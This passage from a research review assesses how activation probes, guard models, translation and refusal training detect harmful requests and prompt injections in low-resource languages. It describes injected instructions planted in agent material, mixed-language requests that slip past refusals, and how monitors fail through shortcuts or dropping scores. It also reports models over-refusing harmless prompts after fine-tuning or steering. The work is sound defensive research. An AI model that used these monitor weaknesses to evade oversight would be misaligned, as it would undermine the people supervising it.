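This supports the view of Aziz and colleagues for Swahili, but the pairs are only a limited test. They control for length and sentence structure, but the harmful words appear only in the harmful version. A probe that responded to the word for violence would do well on these pairs and badly on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts both contain alarming words. Nobody has yet trained probes on XSTest-style questions in Swahili or Amharic, so these models may register the words and not the purpose of the request.

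The results for Yoruba and Zulu are also compatible with those of Aziz and colleagues, who found usable scores for Yoruba in the middle layers. Ifebi and colleagues say the signal in the lowest tier collapses before it reaches the refusal mechanism. But they measured it at a token after the instruction, where the late layers may mostly reflect the decision to answer. Even if the signal fades there, a probe could still detect it at an earlier layer or token.

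Two other measurements point to weaker separation. Silhouette scores fell from the third tier down and were near zero or negative for Guaraní at every layer. Swahili scored well below the other languages in its tier.

Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between the probes' directions in English and in other languages, where 0° means the same direction and 90° means unrelated directions. The angle was 40–65° even for the best-resourced languages and about 85–90° for the lowest tier. These large angles may not mean that English-trained probes work badly in other languages, because probes with thousands of weights and only 770 training prompts can find quite different directions that work equally well. Two English probes trained on different prompts might also be far apart, and without that comparison it is hard to say how much of the angle is due to language.

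They attribute missing refusals in the third tier to a harmfulness signal that is present but too weak to trigger a refusal. If so, languages with a stronger harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction should also have a stronger refusal signal afterwards. That was true in Qwen, with a correlation of 0.53, but the correlation was negative in Aya (−0.79) and Llama (−0.68). A weak signal may contribute to missing refusals, but it doesn't seem to explain the differences between languages in those two models.

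### Requests that mix languages

Mixed-language requests got past the refusals of small models in every resource tier, so a probe that still worked on them would be valuable. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report results in *Latent Safety Probes* that look discouraging at first. They tested harmfulness probes on requests that interleave English with another language, using four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and 100 requests for each of ten languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Tamil, Tagalog, Swahili, Zulu, Yoruba and Georgian.

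The English-trained probes had an average AUROC of 0.503, about chance. Li and colleagues then retrained them on all ten languages, with 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless examples in each, and the average was 0.497. AUROC rose for Mistral and fell for the other three models. In a second run with a larger training set, the average again barely changed, but the change reversed direction for three of the four models, so the differences between models are probably noise. Probes on a 70-billion-parameter model did no better, going from 0.489 to 0.494 after retraining.

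These results can't be evidence about mixed languages, because the English-trained probes also failed on the plain English requests, scoring between 0.474 and 0.576. In another test in the same work, harmfulness probes on the same four models separated harmful from harmless English requests with an average AUROC of 0.98. Something about the mixed-language test must have prevented the probes from working.

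The labels are the most likely cause. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection, and Li and colleagues name no source of harmless requests for this test. The guard model Llama Guard 3 supplied the labels. If all the requests were harmful and the labels recorded whether the model's reply was unsafe, a perfect harmfulness probe would give every request a high score and still have an AUROC of about 0.5, even after retraining on more languages.

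Another reason for caution is that, after retraining, Gemma's probe had the same AUROC, 0.505, in five of the ten languages. This suggests that the probe gave nearly all the requests the same score, as one would expect if the requests were all clearly harmful.

Li and colleagues stress that detecting a harmful request is different from predicting an unsafe reply. In a separate experiment without mixed languages, they trained new probes on labels for the replies, and these predicted unsafe replies to unseen requests with AUROCs of 0.889 to 0.983. Among harmful requests only, the range was 0.810 to 0.973. Activations can support either task, but a probe trained for one shouldn't be evaluated against labels for the other.

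A fair test of mixed languages would need harmless requests built the same way as the harmful ones. *Minionese* already contains such pairs, but Ifebi and colleagues report probe results only for full translations.

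## Detecting injected instructions from activations

An injected instruction can be harmless, like the bakery's, so an injection probe has to detect something other than harm. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) defines an injection as an instruction to an agent, in material it reads, to do something its user did not request. By this definition, an email reminding staff to bring a laptop to a workshop is not an injection, because its instruction is meant for people.

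Wording alone can't identify an injected instruction, since the assistant should obey the bakery's sentence if the user types it. The activations therefore have to reflect where the text came from and whether the model is treating it as a command. For the probe to work on a Swahili email, the activations have to reflect both for Swahili text.

### Where injection probes look

Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) built a detector called TaskTracker, which compares a model's activations before and after it reads outside material. Write *h*₀ for the activation vector when the model has only the user's task, and *h*₁ for the vector after it has also read the email. The detector uses the change:

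Δ = h₁ − h₀

An email that only supplies information should change the model's activations differently from one that sets a new task. Subtracting the activations recorded before the model reads the email from those recorded after removes what they have in common, such as the subject of the user's request.

This subtraction could help or hurt detection in other languages, but the studies discussed here did not test this. Suppose a model adds roughly the same vector to everything it processes in Swahili. The subtraction cancels that vector if the user and the email both use Swahili, but leaves it in Δ if the user writes in English and the email is in Swahili. The detector might then misclassify a change of language as a change of task.

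A simpler design applies a linear probe to a single vector, taken just before the assistant responds. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs injection probes on the material its agents read in many of its products. Such a probe often serves as a first filter that sends suspicious material to a slower check, such as a second language model, rather than blocking it. Each false alarm then leads to one extra check.

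### Eight models and 92 kinds of attack

Dong and colleagues tested this simpler design on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office work, travel booking and Slack messaging. An agent carries out a user's task, such as paying a bill, and may come across an attacker's instructions in a file or message. The researchers combined the four applications with four system prompts and six templates for the attacker's text to get 92 usable settings. They planned about 61,600 runs for each of seven open models and fewer for an eighth, Kimi-K3.

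The probes were trained on eight settings from Slack and office work. The hardest test used 16 settings in which the application, the system prompt and the attack template were all new. AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across the eight models, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59. Model size made little difference. The smallest model, with two billion parameters, scored highest, and Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion, scored 0.960 or 0.977 (the study gives both figures).

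The signal also seems easy to learn. With only 256 training examples, a probe on Qwen3-8B reached 0.909 on the hardest test. Probes also worked on pretraining-only versions of two models, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. This is mildly encouraging for other languages, because pretraining covers far more of them than refusal training does.

The best layer ranged from layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B to layer 92 of 93 in Kimi-K3. Dong and colleagues chose each model's layer by its score on the hardest test, so the published figures show each model's strongest signal. A developer who had to choose the layer in advance might do somewhat worse.

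### Exposure, recognition and obedience

The probe's labels record whether the model was exposed to an injection, not whether it followed the injected instructions. Exposure was easier to detect than whether the attack would succeed. On Qwen3-8B, probes had AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976 for exposure and 0.825 to 0.891 when trained to predict an attack's eventual success.

A model can also identify an injection and still follow it. Dong and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to examine 634 moments when the probe had correctly detected an injection in Qwen3-8B's input. In 47.0% of them, the model identified the risk in its written reasoning but did not guard against it in its next action. In another 30.9%, the reasoning never mentioned the risk.

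When the probe's score passed 0.5, the system defended the model by inserting a short warning at the start of its reasoning. In the settings where attacks worked best, this cut Qwen3-8B's attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9%. The model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks with the defense (69.1%) than without it (65.6%). Inserting the warning at every step lowered the attack success rate about as much, but the model completed only 54.3% of ordinary tasks.

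Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five detectors on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each of two open models. One detector was modelled on this probe. Two others were PIShield, a linear classifier trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones, and Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction. The table gives separate AUROCs for attacks the model obeyed and those it did not.

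| Detector | Qwen3.6, obeyed | Qwen3.6, not obeyed | Gemma 4, obeyed | Gemma 4, not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield was best at detecting failed attacks, perhaps because an obvious injection is easy for both the detector and the model to recognize, while Attention Tracker was best at detecting successful ones. Over all attacks, the exposure probe's AUROC was 0.836 on Qwen3.6 and 0.683 on Gemma 4, far below the figures from AgentDojo. The test material includes some text in other languages, such as an excerpt from Jordanian labor law in Arabic, but the main results pool all languages.

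If a model handles Swahili too poorly to follow an injected instruction, a detector that misses the injection does no harm. An overall AUROC for Swahili includes these failed attacks, so it could make a detector look worse than it is, or better if the detector catches only attacks that would have failed anyway.

### From English to Chinese and back

Dong and colleagues also made a Chinese copy of AgentDojo and repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B. They trained one probe on English runs, one on Chinese runs and one on both, and tested each in the 16 hardest settings in both languages.

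| Training data | Layer | AUROC, English | AUROC, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25 | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| Chinese | 25 | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Both | 34 | 0.972 | 0.981 |

The English-trained probe's AUROC was 0.035 lower in Chinese, and a drop of that size can mean many more missed injections. In the simple scoring model with normally distributed noise, a probe with an AUROC of 0.975 would catch about 67% of injections at a false-positive rate of 1%, while one with an AUROC of 0.940 would catch about 45%. Even the 45% figure assumes a threshold set for Chinese, and the study does not report a detection rate at the English threshold.

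The copy translates the user-facing text and the contents of the emails, files and other material, but keeps the structure of the tasks, tools and injections. It is unclear from the description whether the team also translated the attacker's instructions. If those stayed in English, the result shows that the probe can find English instructions in Chinese documents, which is a much easier form of transfer than finding Chinese instructions.

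The agents also behaved differently in the two languages, which could explain some of the drop. In 2,797 of 23,654 matched moments (about 12%), the labels differed because the agent had just read an injection in one language but not in the other. On the other hand, the drop would probably look larger at another layer, because Dong and colleagues picked layer 25 for having the best average transfer on the test data.

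Transfer from Chinese to English was better than transfer from English to Chinese in 31 of the 36 layers, with the largest gaps around layers 16 to 21. English-to-Chinese transfer was highest at layer 2 and less stable in the middle layers, which is surprising because languages share representations of meaning mainly in the middle layers. Good transfer at layer 2 suggests that the probe may have used a simpler cue than the meaning of the injected instruction.

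English and Chinese are also an unusually favorable pair. Both have a lot of text online, and Qwen's developer, the Chinese company Alibaba, has good reason to train it well in both. Testing one eight-billion-parameter model on this pair can't show what would happen in Swahili or Amharic.

### A classifier tested in 16 other languages

In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) tested linear classifiers on prompt injection and on 16 languages other than English, but not on prompt injection in those languages.

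For each task, they found the direction at each layer that best separated the two classes of training examples. They chose the layer where this direction worked best on 100 separate examples, then trained an ordinary linear classifier on that layer's activations. They did this for eight small models, four of them chat or text-generating models with one to three billion parameters.

The prompt injection test used 5,000 English prompts labeled "jailbreak" or "benign", so it covers attacks typed by users rather than instructions hidden in documents. F1 ranged from 0.80 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 for Llama Prompt Guard 2.

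In the multilingual test, Ermellino and colleagues trained classifiers to separate safe from unsafe prompts in 16 languages. With the best model, Llama-3.2-3B, F1 ranged from 0.750 in Arabic to 0.835 in German. Each language had its own classifier, trained on 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, so the results don't measure transfer from English. The results suggest that a developer with a few hundred labelled examples can train a usable first classifier in languages such as Hindi or Thai, but none of the 16 languages has as little training data as Yoruba or Amharic.

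F1 may also overstate how well some of these classifiers work. BERT-base, which was trained on English text, scored 0.737 in Thai, not far below Llama's 0.773. A detector that flagged every prompt would score 0.67 if half the test prompts were unsafe, and higher if most were.

No one appears to have published results for an injection probe in a low-resource language. The nearest evidence comes from harmfulness probes, including the English-trained ones that Oppong and colleagues tested in Hausa and Twi, and from text classifiers such as Muhtadi and Tazwar's Bangla detector. Neither shows whether a model's activations represent a planted instruction in Swahili as an instruction.

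### Cues that survive translation

Kale and Vishwanath found that a detector can pass the AgentDojo test without examining the model. The positive examples in this test are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negative ones are other moments in the same attacked runs. Injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make the material longer. Without using the wording of the text, a classifier given four numbers about position in the conversation and three about length had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96 in applications it had not been trained on.

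Li, Fan and Zhuang had already warned of this problem in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), which studied an agent that works with images as well as text. Kale and Vishwanath extended the analysis to six text models. They trained probes using Dong and colleagues' method and tested them on harmless cases matched to each attack. One was the same moment in a run without the injection. Another replaced the attacker's request with a harmless notice in the same formatting. A third used a harmless instruction meant for a person, such as the reminder about the laptop.

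They then retrained the probes on data that included cases of the first two kinds and attacks stripped of their formatting. The table shows the median share of each type of text that the probes flagged at the default threshold.

| Text just read | Original, familiar applications | Retrained, familiar | Original, new applications | Retrained, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
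| Harmless notice, attack's formatting | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The original probes did detect something about the injection, with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications for separating an attack from the same moment without it. But they also reacted strongly to the stage of the conversation and to formatting. Retraining reduced false alarms mostly because of the new data. When trained on the original data, the classifier used for retraining still flagged 59% of the injection-free moments and 95% of the harmless notices.

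The false alarms would send many harmless items to the slower check. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that in familiar applications, if 1% of the material contained attacks, the original probe would send about 315,000 of every million items to that check, and the retrained probe would send about 74,000.

These results make the Chinese experiment harder to interpret. The Chinese copy keeps the structure of the tasks and injections, so position and formatting should carry over almost unchanged. A probe that relied on them would transfer well even if the model represented English and Chinese instructions quite differently. This is an inference, because nobody has run the seven-number classifier on the Chinese copy. Running it, and adding Chinese versions of the matched harmless cases, would show how much of the 0.940 reflects the injection itself.

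A probe that has learned to associate length with attacks might also flag harmless messages in languages whose words split into many tokens. For example, an ordinary Amharic email may contain as many tokens as an English email with an injection added.

The last row of the table also looks like a shift in scores. In new applications, the retrained probe flagged only 58% of the attacks without formatting at the default threshold, although it separated them from the same moments without an injection better than the original probe did (AUROC 0.85 against 0.78). If moving from banking to travel can lower the scores this much, moving to another language might too. Resetting the threshold doesn't always favor the retrained probe, which caught 74% of successful attacks against the original's 87% when thresholds were set to flag 1% of normal material in each new application.

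### Trigger words and the style of a dataset

Probes can also learn patterns specific to the collections used to train them. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 collections of harmless prompts and attacks, including jailbreaks, harmful requests and indirect injections. In the usual test, examples from every collection appear in both the training and the test data. Fomin instead left one collection out of training, tested the probe on it, and repeated this for each collection.

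On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. Many of the collections contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe can do well by recognizing where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source collection with up to 96.6% accuracy. The drop was no smaller for collections that contain both kinds of text, so the one-sided collections can't explain all of it. Standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources didn't eliminate it.

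TaskTracker's published results have a related limitation. Fomin writes that Abdelnabi and colleagues tested it on types of attack absent from its training data, but took the test text from the same collections as the training text.

A probe could easily come to rely on language in the same way. If most of the Arabic text in its training set came from a collection of attacks, it might learn to associate Arabic itself with attacks. If the training set had no Arabic, the probe's scores for Arabic text would depend on how the model happens to represent the language. This is again an inference from the English results. A direct test would exclude one language at a time from training, then test the probe on both attacks and harmless text in that language.

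Probes can also learn trigger words as a shortcut. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, cite work by Wang and colleagues (not the group behind PolyRefuse) in which probes were over 98% accurate on familiar data but had learned trigger words and typical phrasing. Such a probe might fail in another language because the words are different. It might also transfer well, if the model represents a word like "override" similarly in both languages, and then raise the same false alarms in the new language. Good transfer therefore doesn't prove that a probe detects injected instructions. Harmfulness probes raised false alarms on harmless questions that contained alarming words, and the problem was much worse in Swahili and Amharic than in English.

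David and Fomin tested a way to make probes less dependent on the source of the text, building on work by Tillman and Mossing. They added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message, and took the activations at the end of that instruction. The system then discarded the instruction so that it didn't affect the model's answer. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points, compared with no added text. No probe was trained on the collection used to test it.

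| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking for a classification helped Llama and Gemma about equally whether or not the labels had a meaning, so the gain doesn't depend on mentioning malice. Qwen gained less, perhaps because its probe was already close to the maximum. The best average gain is less than half the drop that Fomin measured on Llama.

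The method might be more useful across languages than these figures suggest. With an English instruction added, the probe would always read the same English token, whether the message before it was in English or Swahili. That could reduce the shift in scores between languages, although it couldn't give the model an understanding of Swahili that it lacks. This is a guess, because David and Fomin measured changes between collections rather than between languages. Testing it would take little work, since the probe and its training data need only one added sentence.

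## Extending refusals and monitors to more languages

The right way to repair safeguards that fail in Swahili depends on why they fail. If a guard model can't process Swahili, the developer needs to translate its input or train it further. If the main model understands a harmful request but answers it anyway, the developer needs to train it to refuse or add a probe that detects the harmful requests it doesn't refuse.

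| Repair | What it changes | What it needs | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into English before checking | The text the guard reads | A good translator for the language | A guard that doesn't know the language |
| Refusal training in more languages | The model's weights | Refusals and helpful answers in each language | A model that understands harmful requests but answers them |
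| Steering at run time | The model's activations | English prompts, ideally with some in each language | Harmful requests that don't trigger a refusal |
| Training a probe on several languages | The probe's weights and threshold | Harmful and harmless examples in those languages | Scores that shift or weaken outside English |
| Sending uncertain cases to a stronger model | The decision in borderline cases | A second model that knows the language | Borderline scores, but not confident mistakes |

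### Translating into English first

A developer who translates text into English can keep using an English guard and needs no labelled examples in other languages. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study led by Meta, tested this approach for detecting toxic posts in languages ranging from Spanish to Kannada and Amharic. In 13 of 16 languages, the best pairing of a translator with an English classifier had a higher AUROC than the best available classifier that read the original text. This comparison left out classifiers trained on posts from the same source, which scored higher than translation in four of seven languages. Picking the best of many pairings favors translation somewhat, but translation still scored higher in 12 of 16 languages when the researchers used the same multilingual classifier on the original and translated text.

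Translation helped most in languages with a lot of text online, where translators are also better. It could therefore widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages.

A language model used as a translator may also refuse to translate toxic messages, the ones a guard most needs to check. Extra training on translation made Llama 3.1 8B refuse less often in every language, but it improved detection mainly in better-resourced languages. *CultureGuard* (2025), a project that translates training data for guards, used Google Translate partly because it doesn't refuse. The project still had to filter the translations, since translation can change a text's meaning or turn an unsafe example into a safe one.

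*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) presents a safety monitor for 132 languages. It detects the language, translates the text into English with one model, and judges the translation with a three-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. On 500 model responses and their translations, accuracy was 97.2% in English but averaged only 70.4% across the 132 languages. Because the judging model reads only English, nearly all of the loss must come from the earlier steps. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures.

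The translation model originally covered about 50 languages. After further training to add more, it translated the original languages much better than the added ones, with average chrF scores of 57 and 39. The system can also do poorly in a language with plenty of data. In French, it was far less accurate than the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 (70.4% against 87.2%), although it was more accurate in Hindi (85.0% against 72.8%). Real messages may be harder, because Google Translate produced the translations used for both training and testing, and it uses little slang.

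On 100 prompts that combined questions in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese, the system was right 83% of the time and Llama Guard 62%. The system recognizes this style of attack and translates each question separately, so the result may not carry over to prompts that switch languages mid-sentence. *Going PLACES* (2026) offers some evidence on that kind of text, from prompts for image generators. After the non-English parts were translated into English, Google's Perspective API flagged about a fifth of the prompts. It had not flagged roughly a quarter of those in their original mixed-language form. Translation could have helped the filter there, although the comparison judges the filter against its own English results instead of human labels.

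This approach requires a second model call for every message that isn't in English, and Upadhayay and Behzadan warn that their system's computing needs could limit its use. For a probe, the relative increase in computation would be larger, because the developer would have to run the model again on the English text.

These tests cover harmful or toxic content. Planted instructions raise another problem, because a language model used as a translator might follow the bakery's sentence instead of translating it.

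### Refusal training in Hausa

Refusal training in a new language needs example answers in that language, and developers usually get them by translating English ones or having a model write them. Jiang and colleagues describe one method, Self-Defence, in which a language model generates the multilingual training examples itself.

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, tested such training in Hausa. They machine-translated 10,000 English examples, and people corrected 3,000 of the translations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, then with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers. Gemini judged the replies to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts.

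The refusal rate for harmful prompts was 100% for every version, including the original model, which had no Hausa training. However, Gemini counted any reply with nothing harmful in it as a refusal, and 96.2% of the original model's replies were of low quality. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, it produced broken sentences about the shop. The refusal rate therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned to refuse or is too weak in Hausa to comply.

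The other measures do show differences. The quality and helpfulness scores run from 0 to 1.

| Version | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Hausa training | 9.6% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned, 3,000 corrected examples | 40.5% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuned, all 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned on 3,000, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
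| Fine-tuned on 10,000, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning taught the model to refuse in understandable Hausa, but also to refuse many harmless requests. Adding the 7,000 uncorrected translations improved all three measures. A developer with a small budget might therefore do better to translate more examples than to correct a few, though the study didn't compare corrected and uncorrected sets of the same size.

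DPO seems to have mostly undone the fine-tuning, although Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that it teaches a model when to refuse. Both DPO versions ended up close to the original model on every measure in the table. Their sample replies also resemble the original's, with the same broken sentences about the candle shop and the same switch into Chinese on a harmless question. The DPO versions refuse fewer harmless requests, but their answers are rarely useful.

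### Raising the refusal signal at run time

Steering needs no retraining. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, calculates a direction from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts, scales it to length 1 and uses it to set a minimum value for the activations at one layer:

h′ = h + max(0, α − v·h) v

Here *v* is the direction and *α* is the minimum. If *v·h* is below *α*, the method raises it to exactly *α*; otherwise, nothing changes.

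The formula treats harmful and harmless prompts alike. In the earlier Bashkir example, a minimum of 5 would raise both harmful requests (2) and harmless ones (1) to 5, and the model would refuse both. Aziz and colleagues' gate avoids this by adding its direction only when a classifier has labelled the prompt harmful. Without a gate, the method depends on later layers still distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

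Whether they can do so seems to vary by language. The table shows Faruna's results for Qwen2.5-7B at the strongest setting, with the published gains added to the starting rates.

| Language | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, after | Harmless refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igala | 2% | 51% | 6% |
| Igbo | 22% | 60% | 10% |
| Yoruba | 1% | 36% | 24% |
| Hausa | 4% | 55% | 50% |
| Swahili | 2% | 13% | 12% |
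| Arabic | 11% | 1% | 0% |

The method worked fairly well in Igala and Igbo. In Hausa and Swahili, the steered model refused harmful and harmless prompts at nearly the same rate, so it had gained almost no ability to distinguish them. In Arabic, the model refused few prompts before steering, and steering removed most of those refusals. Faruna therefore warns against using the English direction for Arabic.

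The starting rate for Hausa also depends heavily on how a refusal is defined. Faruna found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 4% of harmful Hausa prompts, while Lemofouet and colleagues found that it refused 100%. The prompts differed, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

Mistral-7B gave the best result. Its refusals of harmful Igala prompts rose by 75 percentage points, and it refused only 6% of harmless ones. Even the 75-point rise is an upper bound, because when Faruna read 128 outputs, most of the small models' apparent refusals were statements that they were unsure of the language.

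Llama-3.1-70B's refusals were mostly genuine, and they rose by 96 to 100 points in Yoruba, Igala, Igbo and Hausa. But Faruna did not measure how often this model refused harmless prompts, so it may have refused nearly everything. That is what happened with the smaller Llama-3-8B, which refused 96% to 100% of harmless prompts. (The published gains for that model are also unreliable, since in four of the six languages they would take refusals of harmful prompts above 100%.)

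A variant that steers Llama-3-8B with a single sparse-autoencoder feature changed the model's predictions less. It raised refusals by 70 points in Igbo but only 6 in Yoruba, again with no count of how many harmless requests the model refused.

Faruna argues that steering leaves general ability intact, because scores on a knowledge test fell by less than one point. But for Mistral, that test used a minimum of 2, while the refusal results came from a minimum of 25.

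### Probes trained on more than one language

Training a probe on several languages seems to help, judging by OMNIGUARD and the injection probe that Dong and colleagues trained on English and Chinese. The ten-language retraining by Li and colleagues is inconclusive because of its labels. A developer may not need to train on every language. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages into clusters and trains a text-reading guard on one or two well-resourced languages from each, 13 in all. This should work best for languages with a close relative among the 13.

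A probe for English and Japanese is already in commercial use. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a probe that detects names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agent, so that the Japanese company can remove them before processing the messages further. The probe reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a helper model that runs alongside the main one. A company that uses a closed model can also use probes this way, although they then depend on how well the helper represents each language.

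To avoid using customers' private information, the team trained the probes on invented messages. The best detector, built on sparse-autoencoder features, had an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when the team asked the same Llama model to find the personal data. It cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, which performed about as well. So a small model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't reliably give when asked.

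The sparse-autoencoder features beat ordinary activations in Japanese but not in English. Goodfire notes that the Japanese test used a different version of Llama, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The detector was also trained on both languages, so its results aren't evidence of transfer from English. Its task transfers more easily between languages than detecting harm does, because an email address looks much the same in a Japanese message as in an English one.

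### Google's probes and a second opinion

Kramár and colleagues tested the probes behind Gemini's safeguards on long inputs, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. They report no results by language and don't state which languages their samples of user messages contain, but their results show how badly a probe can fail on input unlike its training data. The table compares the simple averaging probe, the probe they selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a guard. All three look for requests for help with cyberattacks.

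| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

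The averaging probe caught most short attacks but almost no long ones, and testing only on short attacks would not have revealed this. A new language could cause a failure just as large.

The selected probe avoids dilution by averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest result. That design may behave differently across languages. At the token counts assumed earlier, 1.3 per word in English and 5 in Amharic, ten tokens cover about eight English words but two Amharic ones. A message would also contain more windows in Amharic than in English, so a high score by accident would be more likely. Nobody seems to have tested either effect.

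Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system clears messages with low probe scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to Flash. The combination made the fewest errors when Flash received about 8% of cases, though the uncertainty ranges are wide. A cheaper setting still did better than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

This arrangement works only if doubtful cases get scores in the middle range. For example, the system might clear any of the ten messages from the start of the report that score below 2.5, flag those that score above 5.5, and send the rest to the stronger model. In English, it would flag four of the five harmful messages and send the fifth to the stronger model. In the language where every score is 4 lower, it would send three to the stronger model and clear the other two without further review. Both thresholds therefore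 need to be set separately for each language. The stronger model also has to return usable judgments in the language, which Gemini 3.8 Flash often failed to do in *AfriGuard*.

Anthropic has also developed probes as a defense against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) credits outside testers, including British and American government institutes, with attacking various versions of the system. Such testers may find that attacks in some language get through, but measuring how often this happens requires a fixed set of prompts in each language.

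### Checks for each language

A probe's threshold can fail on new prompts even when the language stays the same. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained harmfulness probes for four models on the English prompts of XSTest and set each threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. Toxic prompts from OR-Bench, another English collection, received lower scores, so the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of them.

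A threshold for Swahili should therefore be set using the kind of Swahili text the monitor will process, such as emails if it monitors an email assistant. If the monitor raises no alarms on 300 independent harmless messages, the developer can be about 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such messages with no alarms.

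The same probes may not need retraining every time the model changes. Tsatsos tested them, again only in English, on later versions of each model. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° in those versions, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027.

Harmless test prompts should include hard negatives, which sound dangerous but aren't, in every language. At their default thresholds, these probes flagged at most 3% of everyday instructions but 29% to 42% of hard negatives. The training data should also include hard negatives, so that a guard doesn't learn to treat a language itself as a warning sign. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a multilingual guard, translates each harmful request together with a closely matched harmless one, keeping the two classes balanced in every language. It also reserves a larger share of the examples for testing in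 the languages with the least data, up to 70%.

Evaluations need to report detection and false alarms side by side for each language, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger do for every guard they test. The way people write the language matters too. *BanglaShield* (2026) provides 2,049 test prompts in Bangla script, in Latin letters and mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu, so developers can tell whether a change in results comes from the written form. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) uses a similar design to test thresholds directly, choosing them on 738 English posts and then applying them to 3,017 posts in English, in Tamil and in a mixture of the two.

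Native speakers have to check the answers as well as the translated prompts. In the Hausa study, one harmless prompt asked what *dahu*, a food made from millet, is. One of the fine-tuned models described it as an organization that looks after animals. Gemini rated that answer helpful and its Hausa high quality.
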